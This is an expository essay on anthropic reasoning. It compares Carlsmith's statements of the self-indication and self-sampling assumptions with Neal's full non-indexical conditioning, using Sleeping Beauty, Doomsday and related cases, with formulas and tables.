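# Joe Carlsmith on full non-indexical conditioning and the self-indication assumption

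## Two rules for learning from your own existence

Anthropic reasoning concerns what you can infer from the fact that you exist and find yourself where you do. It comes up in cosmology, where theories differ on how many observers the universe contains, and in arguments about how long humanity will last. Two prominent rules are the self-indication assumption (SIA) and the self-sampling assumption (SSA). SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers share your evidence. SSA favours hypotheses on which the observers who share your evidence make up a larger fraction of some wider group.

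The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared the two rules in four blog posts in 2021, beginning with *SIA > SSA, part 1*. He made the comparison again, more formally, in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022). Radford Neal proposed a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), in 2006. Under FNC, you condition only on the fact that someone has your exact evidence, and you usually get answers very close to SIA's. This agreement seems to support SIA, but judging whether it does requires exact statements of SIA and its main rival.

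### One coin, two answers

You wake up alone in a white room. You read on the wall that God tossed a fair coin and created one person in a room like this if it landed heads, or two people in such rooms if it landed tails. You may take this as true. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

One answer is 1/2. The coin was fair, and somebody was going to wake up and read the message however it landed, so reading it gives you no evidence about the coin. The other answer is 1/3. There is one person you might be if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. If God ran the experiment a thousand times, about 500 people would wake up after heads and about 1,000 after tails. Someone who answers 1/2 can accept that count and still deny that it settles what to believe in a single run. SIA gives 1/3 and SSA gives 1/2. The gap widens as the number of people created by tails grows.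 If tails means a million people, SIA gives heads a probability of about one in a million, while SSA still gives 1/2. Carlsmith opens both the posts and the thesis chapter with this extreme version because it is one of the worst cases for SIA, the rule he favours.

The best-known puzzle of this kind, Sleeping Beauty, involves several moments of one person instead of several people. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and alter her memories so that she can't tell the two awakenings apart. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? People who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and people who answer 1/2 are called halfers.

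The halfer points out that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, that she knew then she would wake up at least once, and that she has apparently learnt nothing since. In the second post, *Telekinesis, reference classes, and other scandals*, Carlsmith replies on SIA's behalf that Beauty should think of herself as one particular moment of a person, which might never have existed and was more likely to exist given tails, rather than as a person who was bound to wake. Her credence in heads therefore goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, and back to 1/2 on Wednesday, when there is only one such moment whichever way the coin landed.

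Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Cian Dorr an argument for 1/3 that relies less on that way of thinking, which not everyone will find natural. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty on both days regardless of the coin, and ring a bell an hour or so later only if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. On waking, she should give 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. If no bell rings, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, and the three remaining possibilities get 1/3 each. SSA agrees about this version, provided that the group from which it treats you as a random draw includes all four awakenings. In the original version, where Beauty sleeps through Tuesday after heads, SSA gives 1/2. A halfer who relies on SSA therefore has to hold that it matters whether the experimenters wake Beauty and then let her rule that awakening out, or never wake her at all, and Carlsmith doesn't think it does.

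### The formulas

Some vocabulary is needed. An objective world is a complete description of what exists, without saying which observer in it is you. Your epistemic situation is all the evidence you have at a given time, including apparent memories and every detail of your experience. Your reference class is the set of observers from which SSA treats you as a random draw. For an objective world $O$, let $n(O)$ be the number of observers in it who are in your epistemic situation, and $r(O)$ the number who are in your reference class. Write $pr$ for the prior and $p$ for the probability after the update. Carlsmith then states SIA as

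$$p(O_x) = \frac{pr(O_x)\, n(O_x)}{\sum_i pr(O_i)\, n(O_i)}$$

and SSA as

$$p(O_x) = \frac{pr(O_x)\, \dfrac{n(O_x)}{r(O_x)}}{\sum_i pr(O_i)\, \dfrac{n(O_i)}{r(O_i)}}$$

The denominators only make the probabilities add up to one, so odds are easier to work with. SIA multiplies each side of the prior odds by its $n$, and SSA multiplies each side by its $n/r$. In the white-room case, $n$ is 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so SIA turns even odds into 1:2 and gives heads a probability of 1/3. If the reference class for SSA is the people God creates, $n/r$ is 1/1 on heads and 2/2 on tails, so the odds stay even and the probability of heads is still 1/2.

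In these formulas, $n$ and $r$ count observers at a time rather than whole lives, so they also cover Beauty's two awakenings. Both rules assign each objective world a probability, then divide it equally among the observers in that world who are in your epistemic situation. For example, if God has put ten exact copies of you in numbered rooms, then under either rule you should assign a 10% probability to being in room 1. This principle of equal division has its critics, but SIA and SSA share it, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

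By default, Carlsmith first takes a more basic prior over objective worlds and conditions it on the fact that some observer is in your epistemic situation. He then applies SIA or SSA to the resulting prior to account for the further fact that the observer is you. Neal's rule includes only the first step.

### Where both rules agree

Carlsmith argues for the second step with a case he calls God's coin toss with equal numbers. This time God makes ten people, each in a white room, whichever way the fair coin lands. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue. If it lands tails, all ten get red. You wake up and see that your jacket is red.

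Under SIA, you compare the number of people in your situation, which is one on heads and ten on tails. The odds of heads to tails go from 1:1 to 1:10, so the probability of heads is 1/11. Under SSA, you compare the proportion of the reference class in your situation. If the reference class is the ten people, those with red jackets make up 1/10 of it on heads and 10/10 on tails, which gives the same odds and the same probability. The results match because there are ten people either way, so the ratio of the proportions equals the ratio of the counts.

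Anyone who refuses to update here stays at 1/2 on heads, and so gives 50% to being the single red-jacketed person of the heads world and 5% to being each of the ten in the tails world. Carlsmith thinks this is plainly a mistake. Before you looked at your jacket you should have been at 1/2 on the coin, with a one-in-ten chance of red given heads and a certainty of red given tails. Seeing red is then ordinary evidence for tails. He treats the case as "square one" for the whole subject, a test that any decent rule has to pass. (A stricter version, in which the red-jacketed people are exact copies, makes trouble for Neal's rule.)

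A variant of the case replaces the nine blue-jacketed people with chimpanzees in a jungle. On heads God creates one person and nine chimpanzees, on tails ten people, and you wake up as a person in a white room. SIA still gives heads a probability of 1/11, because the number of people in your situation is the same as before. SSA gives 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 1/2 if they do not, even though you know that you are not a chimpanzee.

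In *Anthropic Bias*, which gave the two rules their standard statement, Bostrom (2002) excludes rocks, plants and bacteria from those who count. This is partly because, if one room held a man and another held a rock, you could never be in doubt about which you were. He finds a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal harder to classify, and leaves a full answer to later chapters.

If you shrink the reference class to only the observers in your epistemic situation, $n/r$ equals 1 in every world that has any such observer. The update disappears, and SSA gives 1/2 in the equal-numbers case. So SSA needs a class that includes some observers you know you are not, and a reason for choosing one such class over another.

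### Counting only those with your exact evidence

Carlsmith's statement of SIA doesn't include $r$. Under SIA, the number of people in your situation is informative without being taken as a fraction of any larger group, which is why he thinks the rule doesn't need reference classes at all.

The phrase "in your epistemic situation" matters a lot here. When a reader of *SIA > SSA, part 1* asked what it covered, Carlsmith said he meant people who see exactly what you see, down to the wrinkles on their hands and the fading of their jeans. He did not mean everyone who, for all you know about a given objective world, might see exactly that.

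But God never promised to make exact copies in the white rooms, so it isn't obvious that $n$ is 2 on tails. The thesis answers with a small model. Suppose that there are only two possible epistemic situations, A and B. God tosses a coin to decide between one person and two, and then tosses another coin for each person to decide whether they get A or B. You find yourself in A. Four objective worlds are left:

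| Objective world | Prior odds | People in A | Odds under SIA | Odds under SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: A | 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tails: A and A | 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tails: A and B | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Tails: B and A | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Heads has probability 2/6 under SIA and 2/4 under SSA, the same 1/3 and 1/2 as when both tails people are exact copies. So under these two rules, speaking loosely of "two people in your situation" gives the same answer as the longer calculation over finer worlds, as long as the small details of each person's experience are independent of the coin.

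Bostrom introduced SIA differently. In *Anthropic Bias*, it is an optional addition to SSA. According to SIA, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few, other things equal. In his example, a machine tosses a coin and creates either one man with a black beard or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. With SSA alone, the probability that you are the only man is 1/2 while you are in the dark, and 2/3 once the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. Adding SIA changes these probabilities to 1/3 and 1/2.

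According to Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, a critique of SIA, writers from Dennis Dieks in 1992 onwards introduced an assumption of this kind to cancel the Doomsday Argument, which uses SSA to infer from our early place in human history that humanity will probably end soon. Carlsmith's version of that argument compares two hypotheses, one with 200 billion humans in total and one with 200 trillion, and starts with 10% on the smaller. If the reference class is all humans, SSA multiplies the odds by 1,000 in favour of the smaller total, raising its probability from 10% to about 99%. Adding Bostrom's SIA multiplies the odds by 1,000 in favour of the larger total, which returns the probability of the smaller one to 10%.

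The cancellation is general. Carlsmith calls the added assumption R-SIA, for "reference-class SIA". It scales the prior by $r$, SSA then scales by $n/r$, and the product is $n$. The two presentations always give the same verdicts, so his objection to the older one is to the steps it makes you accept along the way. It includes a reference class that has no effect on the result, and it corrects one enormous update with another. His own version needs no such correction in the doomsday case. You already know that you are an early human, and the extra people in the longer future are not in your situation, so the odds never change. This seems a fair point in his favour. Ćirković calls SIA an ad hoc hypothesis, and that charge is much easier to make against an assumption that offsets another update than against a rule that stands alone, though restating the rule does not remove its odd consequences.

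The older wording also encourages the slogan that SIA favours worlds with more observers, which is right only where the extra observers might, for all you know, be you. If your jacket is red, SIA gives no extra weight to a hypothesis that adds a trillion people in blue jackets. SIA does without reference classes, but *Telekinesis, reference classes, and other scandals* concedes that it has somewhat related problems over how to count the people in your situation.

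### Better, not true

The other three posts build on these definitions. The second sets out the objections to SSA, the third is a short aside on betting, and the fourth defends SIA against its critics. Carlsmith's main objection to SSA, apart from the arbitrariness of reference classes, is that it can make you nearly certain how a fair coin will land before anyone tosses it, if one outcome would lead to the creation of many more people. It can even make you expect a boulder to swerve away from a puppy because you have resolved to create a trillion people if it doesn't.

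Carlsmith grants that SIA has ugly results of its own. It can make a philosopher hugely confident in one cosmological theory over another merely because the first contains more observers. He also thinks it leads to certainty that the universe is infinite, a case in which its formula stops giving usable answers. In *SIA > SSA, part 1* he therefore calls SIA "better" than SSA, rather than "true" or "best", and thinks it plausible that the best theory is neither of them. He still expects the best theory to give 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty.

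## How full non-indexical conditioning works and when it matches SIA

Neal (2006) introduced full non-indexical conditioning in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, fifteen years before Carlsmith wrote his posts. The paper proposes abandoning both SIA and SSA and instead following an ordinary principle of statistics, which is to condition on all the information you have.

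In practice, people condition on only a small part of what they know. To forecast tomorrow's weather, you need the barometric pressure but not the name of your kindergarten teacher. Omitting the name is only a shortcut, because conditioning on an irrelevant fact never changes the answer. In anthropic puzzles it is hard to tell which facts are irrelevant, so Neal conditions on everything, including every detail of your memories.

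Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) means conditioning on everything you know except indexical information, which is information about which observer, place or time in the world is yours. "Someone with exactly these memories exists" is non-indexical because it is true or false of an objective world. "I am the one with these memories" is indexical because it also picks out an observer. Under FNC, you condition on the first statement and ignore the second. You rule out every objective world in which $n$, the number of observers in your epistemic situation, is zero, and keep the relative odds of the other worlds the same.

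Neal gives an example to show that full non-indexical conditioning doesn't go wrong in ordinary cases, as it might seem to. Experimenters recruit you and possibly other people. All you know is that the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each of you goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that somebody in the experiment got that sequence, a total of 20 comes out about seven times as likely as a total of 1. That can't be right, because you were bound to get some sequence, so the one you got shouldn't change your estimate of the total, while your being recruited should favour 20 over 1 by 20 to 1.

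Neal gets the 20 to 1 ratio without any indexical fact, by adding the rest of what you know. You know that the experiment included someone with your age, hair colour, schooling and taste in music who tossed heads, tails, tails. The chance that any one recruit fits this description is tiny, so the chance that at least one of 20 recruits fits it is almost exactly 20 times the chance for a single recruit. This is why the conditioning must be "full". The tiny chance may come from a random process, or it may just express your ignorance about what it takes for the world to produce someone with your memories.

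### The complaint against SSA and SIA

Neal calls SSA and SIA ad hoc. He sees no convincing reason to accept either, and both require a reference class. Bostrom compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many statisticians accept as partly subjective. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while deciding whether apes, or descendants with computers in their brains, belong in our reference class is at most an ethical judgement. He argues that this judgement shouldn't affect what you believe about the chances of colonising the galaxy.

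Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, uses strings of digits to explain the appeal of Neal's approach. Suppose a world is an infinite string of ones and zeros, and you have seen that yours begins 1011. You may as well ask which worlds are likely given 1011, rather than given only that at least two of the first three digits are ones, since you know more than that.

Neal had Bostrom's version of SIA in mind. The reference class cancels out when this SIA is combined with SSA, so he suspects that SSA plus SIA is not the clearest description of the reasoning. His example is the theory that bacteria are intelligent. Earth has about $10^{21}$ times as many bacteria as humans, so Bostrom's SIA first multiplies the odds of the theory by $10^{21}$. SSA then divides them by $10^{21}$, because you turned out to be human. Under FNC the odds stay the same throughout, because whether bacteria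 are intelligent doesn't affect the chance that someone with your memories exists.

They never change under Carlsmith's formula either, since it has no reference class. Neal's remaining complaint is that anyone who multiplies by $n$ is doing more than conditioning on evidence and needs to justify the extra step.

### Sleeping Beauty and the Doomsday Argument

Neal argues, against the halfer, that Beauty learns something when she wakes. The experimenters make sure that nothing reveals the day, but the two awakenings still differ in detail. A fly on the wall may crawl upwards on Monday and downwards on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate, blood sugar and thoughts will differ a little. On Sunday, the chance that she would ever have the exact experiences she has on this awakening was tiny. But tails gives them two chances to occur and heads gives them only one, so they were about twice as likely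 on tails. The even odds of heads to tails become about 1:2, and the probability of heads is about 1/3. The direction of the fly is not a clue to the coin or the day, and any other equally specific experience would have led to the same update.

If the experimenters then tell Beauty that it is Monday, her new evidence could have arisen on only one awakening however the coin landed, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2. A halfer who updates in the usual way must move from 1/2 to 2/3 on the same news. Neal finds this ridiculous, since Beauty is now like anyone who has slept well and has to guess the toss of a fair coin. Bostrom avoids the 2/3 by changing the reference class when she learns the day, but Neal rejects this because it relies on very narrow classes.

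Neal also asks what a halfer could be conditioning on. If each awakening had a unique "essence" and Beauty somehow knew the essence of this one, a second awakening would not give her evidence another chance to occur, because it would have the wrong essence. The answer would then be 1/2. Neal sees no reason to believe in essences unless ignoring them leads to implausible results.

In his version of the Doomsday Argument, you are roughly the 60-billionth human, and you start with even odds between a total of $10^{11}$ humans and a total of $10^{14}$, the larger one if we colonise the galaxy. SSA again shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the smaller total. Under FNC, you ask how likely it is on each hypothesis that someone exists with this birth rank and all your other memories. This chance is minute but equal on both, because later births don't affect who the 60-billionth human was.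 The odds therefore stay even, as they do under SIA. Tomasik gives a smaller example in which you are the 12th person, and your existence is as likely in a history of 15 people as in one of 15 million.

Neal gives an example to show how strange SSA is. Suppose archaeologists find that $10^{11}$ more people lived in ancient China than anyone had thought. You would raise your estimate of your birth rank to about 160 billion, and your estimate of the total number of humans if we don't colonise the galaxy to about $2 \times 10^{11}$. Under SSA, the discovery doubles the odds that we will colonise the galaxy, while under FNC it doesn't change them.

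### Asking a companion

These results show that FNC gives the thirder's answer and blocks the Doomsday Argument, but halfers and doomsayers will not count that in its favour. Neal's independent test uses imaginary companions. It relies on the principle that if an intelligent friend has all your information and reaches a different conclusion, you should suspect your reasoning.

Beauty's companion is a Prince. The experimenters put him to sleep in the same room and wake him on both Monday and Tuesday whatever the coin does, erasing his memory in between. Suppose he wakes and finds Beauty awake too. The chance of this was 1/2 if the coin landed heads, since she then sleeps through Tuesday, and 1 if it landed tails. So he should assign 1/3 to heads, by ordinary reasoning that a halfer can accept. He tells Beauty, who knows everything he knows and agrees that his reasoning is right for him, so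 it is hard to see why her own answer should be 1/2. She could also have worked out his answer without hearing it, so nothing changes if he stays behind a curtain, as long as she knows he is there. Neal then asks whether removing the Prince altogether could really matter.

If Beauty applies SSA with only her own awakenings as the reference class, she gets 1/2 and disagrees with the Prince. If both use a class containing his awakenings and hers, they agree on 2/5, an answer nobody had proposed and one that depends on the number of companions. If they use all human awakenings, they agree on roughly 1/3. So someone who relies on SSA can pass the test, but only by giving up the answer 1/2.

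A halfer can still object that the Prince could have found Beauty asleep, but she could never have found herself asleep, so perhaps "she is awake" is evidence for him in a way that "I am awake" is not for her. Neal's test relies on the assumption that people who share all non-indexical information should agree, which a defender of indexical evidence may deny.

His Sailor's Child problem makes the denial harder to sustain. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he will have one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. You are his child and know all this, but you don't know which city comes first. He had a 1/2 chance of having a child with your mother if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one with her if it landed tails, so the probability of heads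 is 1/3. Your mother can reach the same answer by a routine calculation, because she exists in every version of the story. The problem involves no tampering with memory, and nobody is tempted to think that the two children would have identical lives.

Neal also uses companions in cosmology. On a theory he takes from the physicist L. S. Marochnik, Earth-like planets form only in a special region of the galaxy. Suppose that region holds a tenth of the stars, and that on a rival theory such planets form everywhere. If the two theories start at even odds, both FNC and SIA favour the rival by 10 to 1, because it provides ten times as many planets that might have produced you. Now imagine that, on both theories, beings of plasma live in every star, including the Sun. When the ones in the Sun discover us, they find an inhabited planet around a star they had no reason to think special. This is ordinary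 evidence for the rival theory, again by 10 to 1.

The method fails when two theories disagree about the size of the whole universe. If one theory has a trillion times as many galaxies as the other, then under FNC you favour it by a factor of a trillion, and Neal admits that no plausible story about companions supports this. He keeps the rule anyway, because he thinks we have no sound way of assigning priors to such theories. Companions also can't help us choose between FNC and SIA, since both rules pass the test.

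### Where the match comes from

Take a hypothesis on which $N$ observers exist, each with an independent chance $e$ of being in your epistemic situation. Under FNC, you multiply the prior of the hypothesis by the probability that at least one of them is:

$$P(n \ge 1) = 1 - (1-e)^N = Ne - \frac{N(N-1)}{2}e^2 + \dots$$

Under SIA, you weight each objective world by its own $n$. Summing over the worlds where the hypothesis is true gives the expected value of $n$, which is $Ne$. So the SIA weight is the first term of the FNC weight, and the remaining terms hardly matter when $Ne$ is small. If $Ne$ is 0.01, the FNC weight is about 0.00995. If $Ne$ is 1 and $N$ is large, the FNC weight is about 0.63. It never exceeds 1, however large $Ne$ becomes.

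For a person with human memories, $Ne$ is very small unless the universe is enormous. Neal supposes that each of the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons stores a single bit, which allows about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different sets of memories. He estimates that the observable universe would only ever contain about $10^{42}$ observers, even if every star had an inhabited planet. He sets aside the case of an infinite universe, which would contain someone with your exact memories on any theory. In the cosmology paper *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) accept the consequence of such a case, which is that our data can't distinguish between two models that are both certain to contain it somewhere, however many copies each contains.

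The size of the mismatch is easiest to see in the earlier model of one person on heads against two on tails, with $K$ equally likely epistemic situations in place of just A and B. Here $e = 1/K$, so the FNC weight is $1/K$ for heads and $1 - (1 - 1/K)^2 = (2K-1)/K^2$ for tails. The probability of heads is therefore

$$\frac{1/K}{1/K + (2K-1)/K^2} = \frac{K}{3K-1}$$

| Possible situations ($K$) | Heads under FNC | Excess over SIA's 1/3 |
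|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/15 |
| 10 | 10/29 | 1/87 |
| 1,000 | 1000/2999 | 1/8997 |

With $K = 2$, FNC leaves the prior odds of the four surviving worlds at 2:1:1:1, so the probability of heads is 2/5. SIA also doubles the weight of the world in which both people are in A, which makes the probability 2/6, or 1/3. As $K$ grows, that world becomes so improbable that doubling its weight has almost no effect. For any real person, $K$ is so large that no bet or experiment could reveal the difference between FNC's answer and 1/3.

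Van Horn, in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, does the same calculation for Beauty but allows the awakenings to be dependent. Let $q$ be the chance, given tails, that if one awakening produces her exact experiences, the other does too. Tails is then $2 - q$ times as likely as heads to produce those experiences at least once, so the probability of heads is $1/(3-q)$. If the awakenings are independent, $q$ is $1/K$, which gives the formula above.

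The answer depends on the setup. If Beauty is a computer program and the experimenters feed her the same inputs on both days, $q$ is 1 and she should answer 1/2. If her only inputs are random bits, she starts at 1/2, moves to 2/5 after the first bit and 4/11 after the second, and gets closer to 1/3 with each further bit. The experimenters can also make the answer exactly 1/3 by drawing a black or white marble to put beside her bed on Monday and swapping it for the other color if they wake her on Tuesday. The two awakenings then can't match, so $q$ is 0. The Sailor's Child also gives exactly 1/3 if two children with different mothers in different cities could never have the same evidence.

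### The exact condition

These cases all follow from one identity, which does not require the observers to be independent:

$$E[n] = P(n \ge 1) \times E[n \mid n \ge 1]$$

The left side is the weight a hypothesis gets under SIA, and the first factor on the right is its weight under FNC. The second factor is the number of observers you should expect to share your evidence, given that at least one does. The two rules therefore agree exactly when this factor is the same on every hypothesis being compared. When it differs between two hypotheses, multiplying their FNC odds by the ratio of its values gives their SIA odds. In the A and B model, the factor is 1 on heads and 4/3 on tails, so FNC's odds of 2:3 become 2:4 under SIA.

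FNC and SIA can agree even when there are exact copies of you. Suppose God tosses a coin and makes ten exact copies of you if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he tosses again to decide between making the same ten and making nobody. The odds of heads to tails are 1:2 under FNC and 5:10, the same ratio, under SIA. The two disagree only when the hypotheses differ in how many copies to expect if there are any.

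The simplest way to meet the condition is for you to have no copies. Then $n$ is always 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that you exist. Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, points out that SIA is then ordinary Bayesian updating. If a theory has prior $p$ and gives you a chance $q$ of existing, you multiply $p$ by $q$ and renormalise, as an outside observer would on learning that you exist. A theory on which life arises easily gains probability because it makes your existence more likely. The update makes other observers more probable only to the extent that their existence depends on the same conditions as yours.

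Armstrong extends the point to people who do have exact copies. Suppose a million copies of you each toss a coin sixty times. The chance that any two see the same sequence is less than one in two million, so each copy will almost certainly have unique evidence. Updating on that evidence gives the SIA answer, and Armstrong describes this as the trick behind FNC. Before the first toss, however, all the copies are in the same epistemic situation. Armstrong observes in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* that FNC gives no weight to the number of copies at that stage, whereas SIA counts them all from the start.

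## What Carlsmith says about Neal, and whether agreement is support

Carlsmith does not discuss full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) in his posts. He compares SIA with SSA, and says in *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021) that he doesn't try to survey other theories and that one of them may already be better than both. When a reader asked why he had left out a rival theory other than FNC, he answered that he hadn't yet spent much time on anything besides SIA and SSA.

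Carlsmith mentions Neal in three footnotes to the thesis chapter on SIA and SSA. He notes how close Neal's answers come to SIA's, then criticises Neal's rule. He doesn't offer the closeness as evidence for SIA, so the argument that FNC supports SIA is not his.

### The footnotes

The small model with two epistemic situations, A and B, is Case 2 in one of these footnotes. Carlsmith compares it with a simpler Case 1, in which God also creates one person on heads and two on tails but puts everyone in A. In both cases you find yourself in A.

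Case 1 has two objective worlds, at odds of 1:1, while Case 2 has the same four as before, at 2:1:1:1. (Carlsmith mistakenly gives the odds here from before you rule out the worlds that contain only B, but his later figures are right.) Under SIA you double the weight of the world with two people in A, so the odds become 1:2 in Case 1 and 2:2:1:1 in Case 2. Heads gets 1/3 in both cases.

Carlsmith says that on Neal's view you stick with the prior. The ratio stays at 1:1 in Case 1, so heads gets 1/2, and at 2:1:1:1 in Case 2, so heads gets 2/5. He adds that the answer quickly approaches the thirder's as the number of possible situations grows. In the footnote, he only wants to show that he can speak loosely of "two people in your situation" without affecting the debate between SIA and SSA, and he mentions Neal as someone for whom the loose talk would matter.

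Carlsmith mentions FNC in another footnote to the thesis, where he asks whether anyone has found an "Anthropic Theory X", a theory better than both SIA and SSA. He treats FNC as a variant of views that try to avoid anthropic updating altogether, and says that it "behaves much like SIA" as long as no fine-grained world contains two people in exactly your situation. If some world does, he thinks FNC fails in the same way as those views, and he agrees with Arntzenius and Dorr that Neal has no good reason to ignore such worlds. He therefore rejects FNC as a replacement for SIA.

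### Neal's rule inside Carlsmith's procedure

The thesis connects the two rules more closely than these footnotes suggest. Carlsmith's default procedure starts by applying Neal's entire rule, then multiplies by $n$ under SIA or by $n/r$ under SSA.

Carlsmith doesn't draw attention to this, and he says his account of the prior isn't central to his argument. But the point follows from his definitions, and it changes how the dispute looks. The table gives the probability of heads at each stage of the one-or-two-people case when SSA's reference class is everyone God creates.

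| Equally likely situations | After conditioning on someone being in yours (FNC) | After then applying SIA | After applying SSA instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 | 1000/2999 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With only one possible situation, SIA's entire update comes from multiplying by $n$, and SSA leaves the prior unchanged. With 1,000, conditioning moves you from 1/2 to almost exactly 1/3 before you apply either rule. SIA then makes a tiny correction, while SSA takes you all the way back to 1/2. Real people have far more than 1,000 possible situations, so conditioning brings them even closer to 1/3. If you describe your evidence in full and follow Carlsmith's procedure, the halfer relying on SSA therefore makes the large second update, although people usually describe the halfer as keeping the prior and the thirder as making a strange extra update.

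This is easy to miss because Carlsmith mostly bases his prior of 1/2 on the coin, which amounts to describing the evidence coarsely. He concedes in the footnote with the two cases that someone who builds the prior his way may have to be more careful about how finely they divide the worlds.

Carlsmith replied in the comments to the first post that SIA counts only people with your exact evidence. He regards talk of people who merely might have it, such as "the person in room 2", as shorthand for a set of objective worlds in which the exact matches are in different places. In ordinary life there is at most one exact match, so once you have ruled out the worlds without one, multiplying by the number of matches, $n$, changes nothing. The hypotheses still differ in how many people might have turned out to be the match, and FNC accounts for this through the probability that a match exists.

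### The case for support

The argument from agreement relies on how little Neal assumes. He uses no premise about people who might have existed and no reference class, yet he gets about 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty and no shift in the Doomsday Argument. If a rule with such different foundations gives the same answers as SIA, those answers look less like products of an odd assumption, and SIA looks more plausible.

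Support for SIA would be useful, because Carlsmith has no satisfying explanation, by his own standards, of why it should be right. In the story he uses most, God fills the world by pulling people from a hat of possible people. A world with more people in your situation needs more draws, so it is more likely to include you. But if the hat contains infinitely many people, any finite number of draws has no chance of including you.

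In another version, you spread your credence over all the people in your situation who might exist, in proportion to how likely each is to exist. Beauty's credence in heads is then 1/3. But now that she thinks tails more likely, she should also think the two tails awakenings more likely to exist than the heads one. If she reweights, her credence in heads falls to 1/5, then 1/9, and on towards zero. Carlsmith could stipulate that she does this only once, but the story contains no reason for this. He calls the lack of an intuitive picture a significant barrier to really believing in SIA.

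FNC gives you the factor of two without a hat of possible people. In his example of the recruited subjects, Neal first works the problem out with indexical information. If the experimenters recruit $n$ people from a pool of $M$, the chance that you are among them is $n/M$, so your being there favours larger values of $n$ in direct proportion. This isn't mysterious, because the $M$ people exist anyway. SIA needs the same proportionality where there is no such pool, and the hat is an attempt to supply one. Under FNC, the proportionality comes from the tiny chance that any given person would have your exact memories. For real people, then, FNC gives a thirder a justification that doesn't depend on any view about possible people, and this seems to be the best thing it does for SIA.

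### What the agreement can't show

Neal knew that his answers matched SIA's but still abandoned SIA. If conditioning on your evidence already gives 1/3, then 1/3 being correct is no reason to add a rule about counting observers.

The test itself also has a problem, because for real people multiplying by $n$ changes nothing, and cases where a step makes no difference can't be evidence for taking it. Similarly, SIA and SSA agree in God's coin toss with equal numbers, but Carlsmith doesn't conclude from this that fractions of a reference class matter.

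SSA, like SIA, is related to FNC. It gives the same probabilities as FNC if its reference class contains only the observers in your exact situation, because $n/r$ is then 1 in every surviving world. In a comment on the fourth post, Jesse Clifton defends this smallest class as the straightforward Bayesian view. He argues that if a person is just a sequence of experiences, you should think of yourself as a draw from the sequences that fit your evidence in the actual world, and leave out those that merely might have existed. He compares this to drawing a ball from an urn that is equally likely to hold 10 balls or 100. You don't conclude that the urn is ten times as likely to hold 100 just because you could then have drawn more balls.

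The comparison works for exact copies. Suppose instead that each ball has a tiny chance of carrying a particular serial number, and you learn that some ball in the urn carries it. Then the fuller urn is about ten times as likely. Your memories are like the serial number, so Clifton's version of SSA, applied to everything a real person knows, also gives almost exactly 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. Someone who refuses to count observers can therefore claim the same agreement that was supposed to favour counting them.

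### A shared cost

FNC also agrees with SIA where SIA looks worst. In the Presumptuous Philosopher case, one cosmological theory implies a trillion observers and another implies a trillion trillion. The ordinary evidence favors neither, and scientists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. FNC gives the same odds, as long as neither universe is large enough for your exact memories to be likely to occur in it.

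Carlsmith suggests that this may be a "good bullet", a counterintuitive result worth accepting because the attempts to avoid it are worse. He also doubts that a thirder can avoid it. If you give tails a probability of 2/3 when it produces two awakenings, you should be extremely confident of tails when it produces a zillion, and the Presumptuous Philosopher is much the same case in a scientific setting. He thinks that thirding, "regardless of its justification", basically favours worlds with more people in your epistemic situation.

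FNC is a good test of that claim because it gives thirders a different justification for their answer. Read strictly, the claim is false, since under FNC you never favour a world with two exact matches over a world with one. But you do favour hypotheses with more people who might have been the match, and the trillion-to-one odds follow from that. So someone who wants to keep 1/3 and escape the Presumptuous Philosopher gains nothing by giup SIA for FNC. This does support Carlsmith's position, though only defensively. The usual objection to SIA also applies to a rule that doesn't count observers at all, so it can't be an objection to counting them in particular.

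### Getting from Neal's answer to the count

A defender of SIA can try to justify the count directly by treating it as plain Bayesian updating. Carlsmith describes a version in which the basic prior makes "I exist" more probable in worlds with more observers. Conditioning on your evidence in the standard way then gives the factor of $n$ without any special rule. He thinks SIA can take this form, but some versions of SSA can't. Armstrong similarly argues that SIA is Bayesian updating on your own existence. A 2021 paper by Thomas takes a related approach with a principle called Weighting, which gives results like SIA's where objective chances are available. As Carlsmith understands him, Thomas sees Weighting as a competitor to SIA, because he takes SIA to imply that you can't know a priori that you exist. Carlsmith replies that SIA's arithmetic doesn't commit you to this.

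These versions answer Neal's complaint that SIA adds something to conditioning. But they do so by moving the count of observers into the prior, and someone who doubts that "I exist" is more likely in a world with more observers will doubt that prior too. FNC can't settle whether it is more likely, because Neal never conditions on "I exist".

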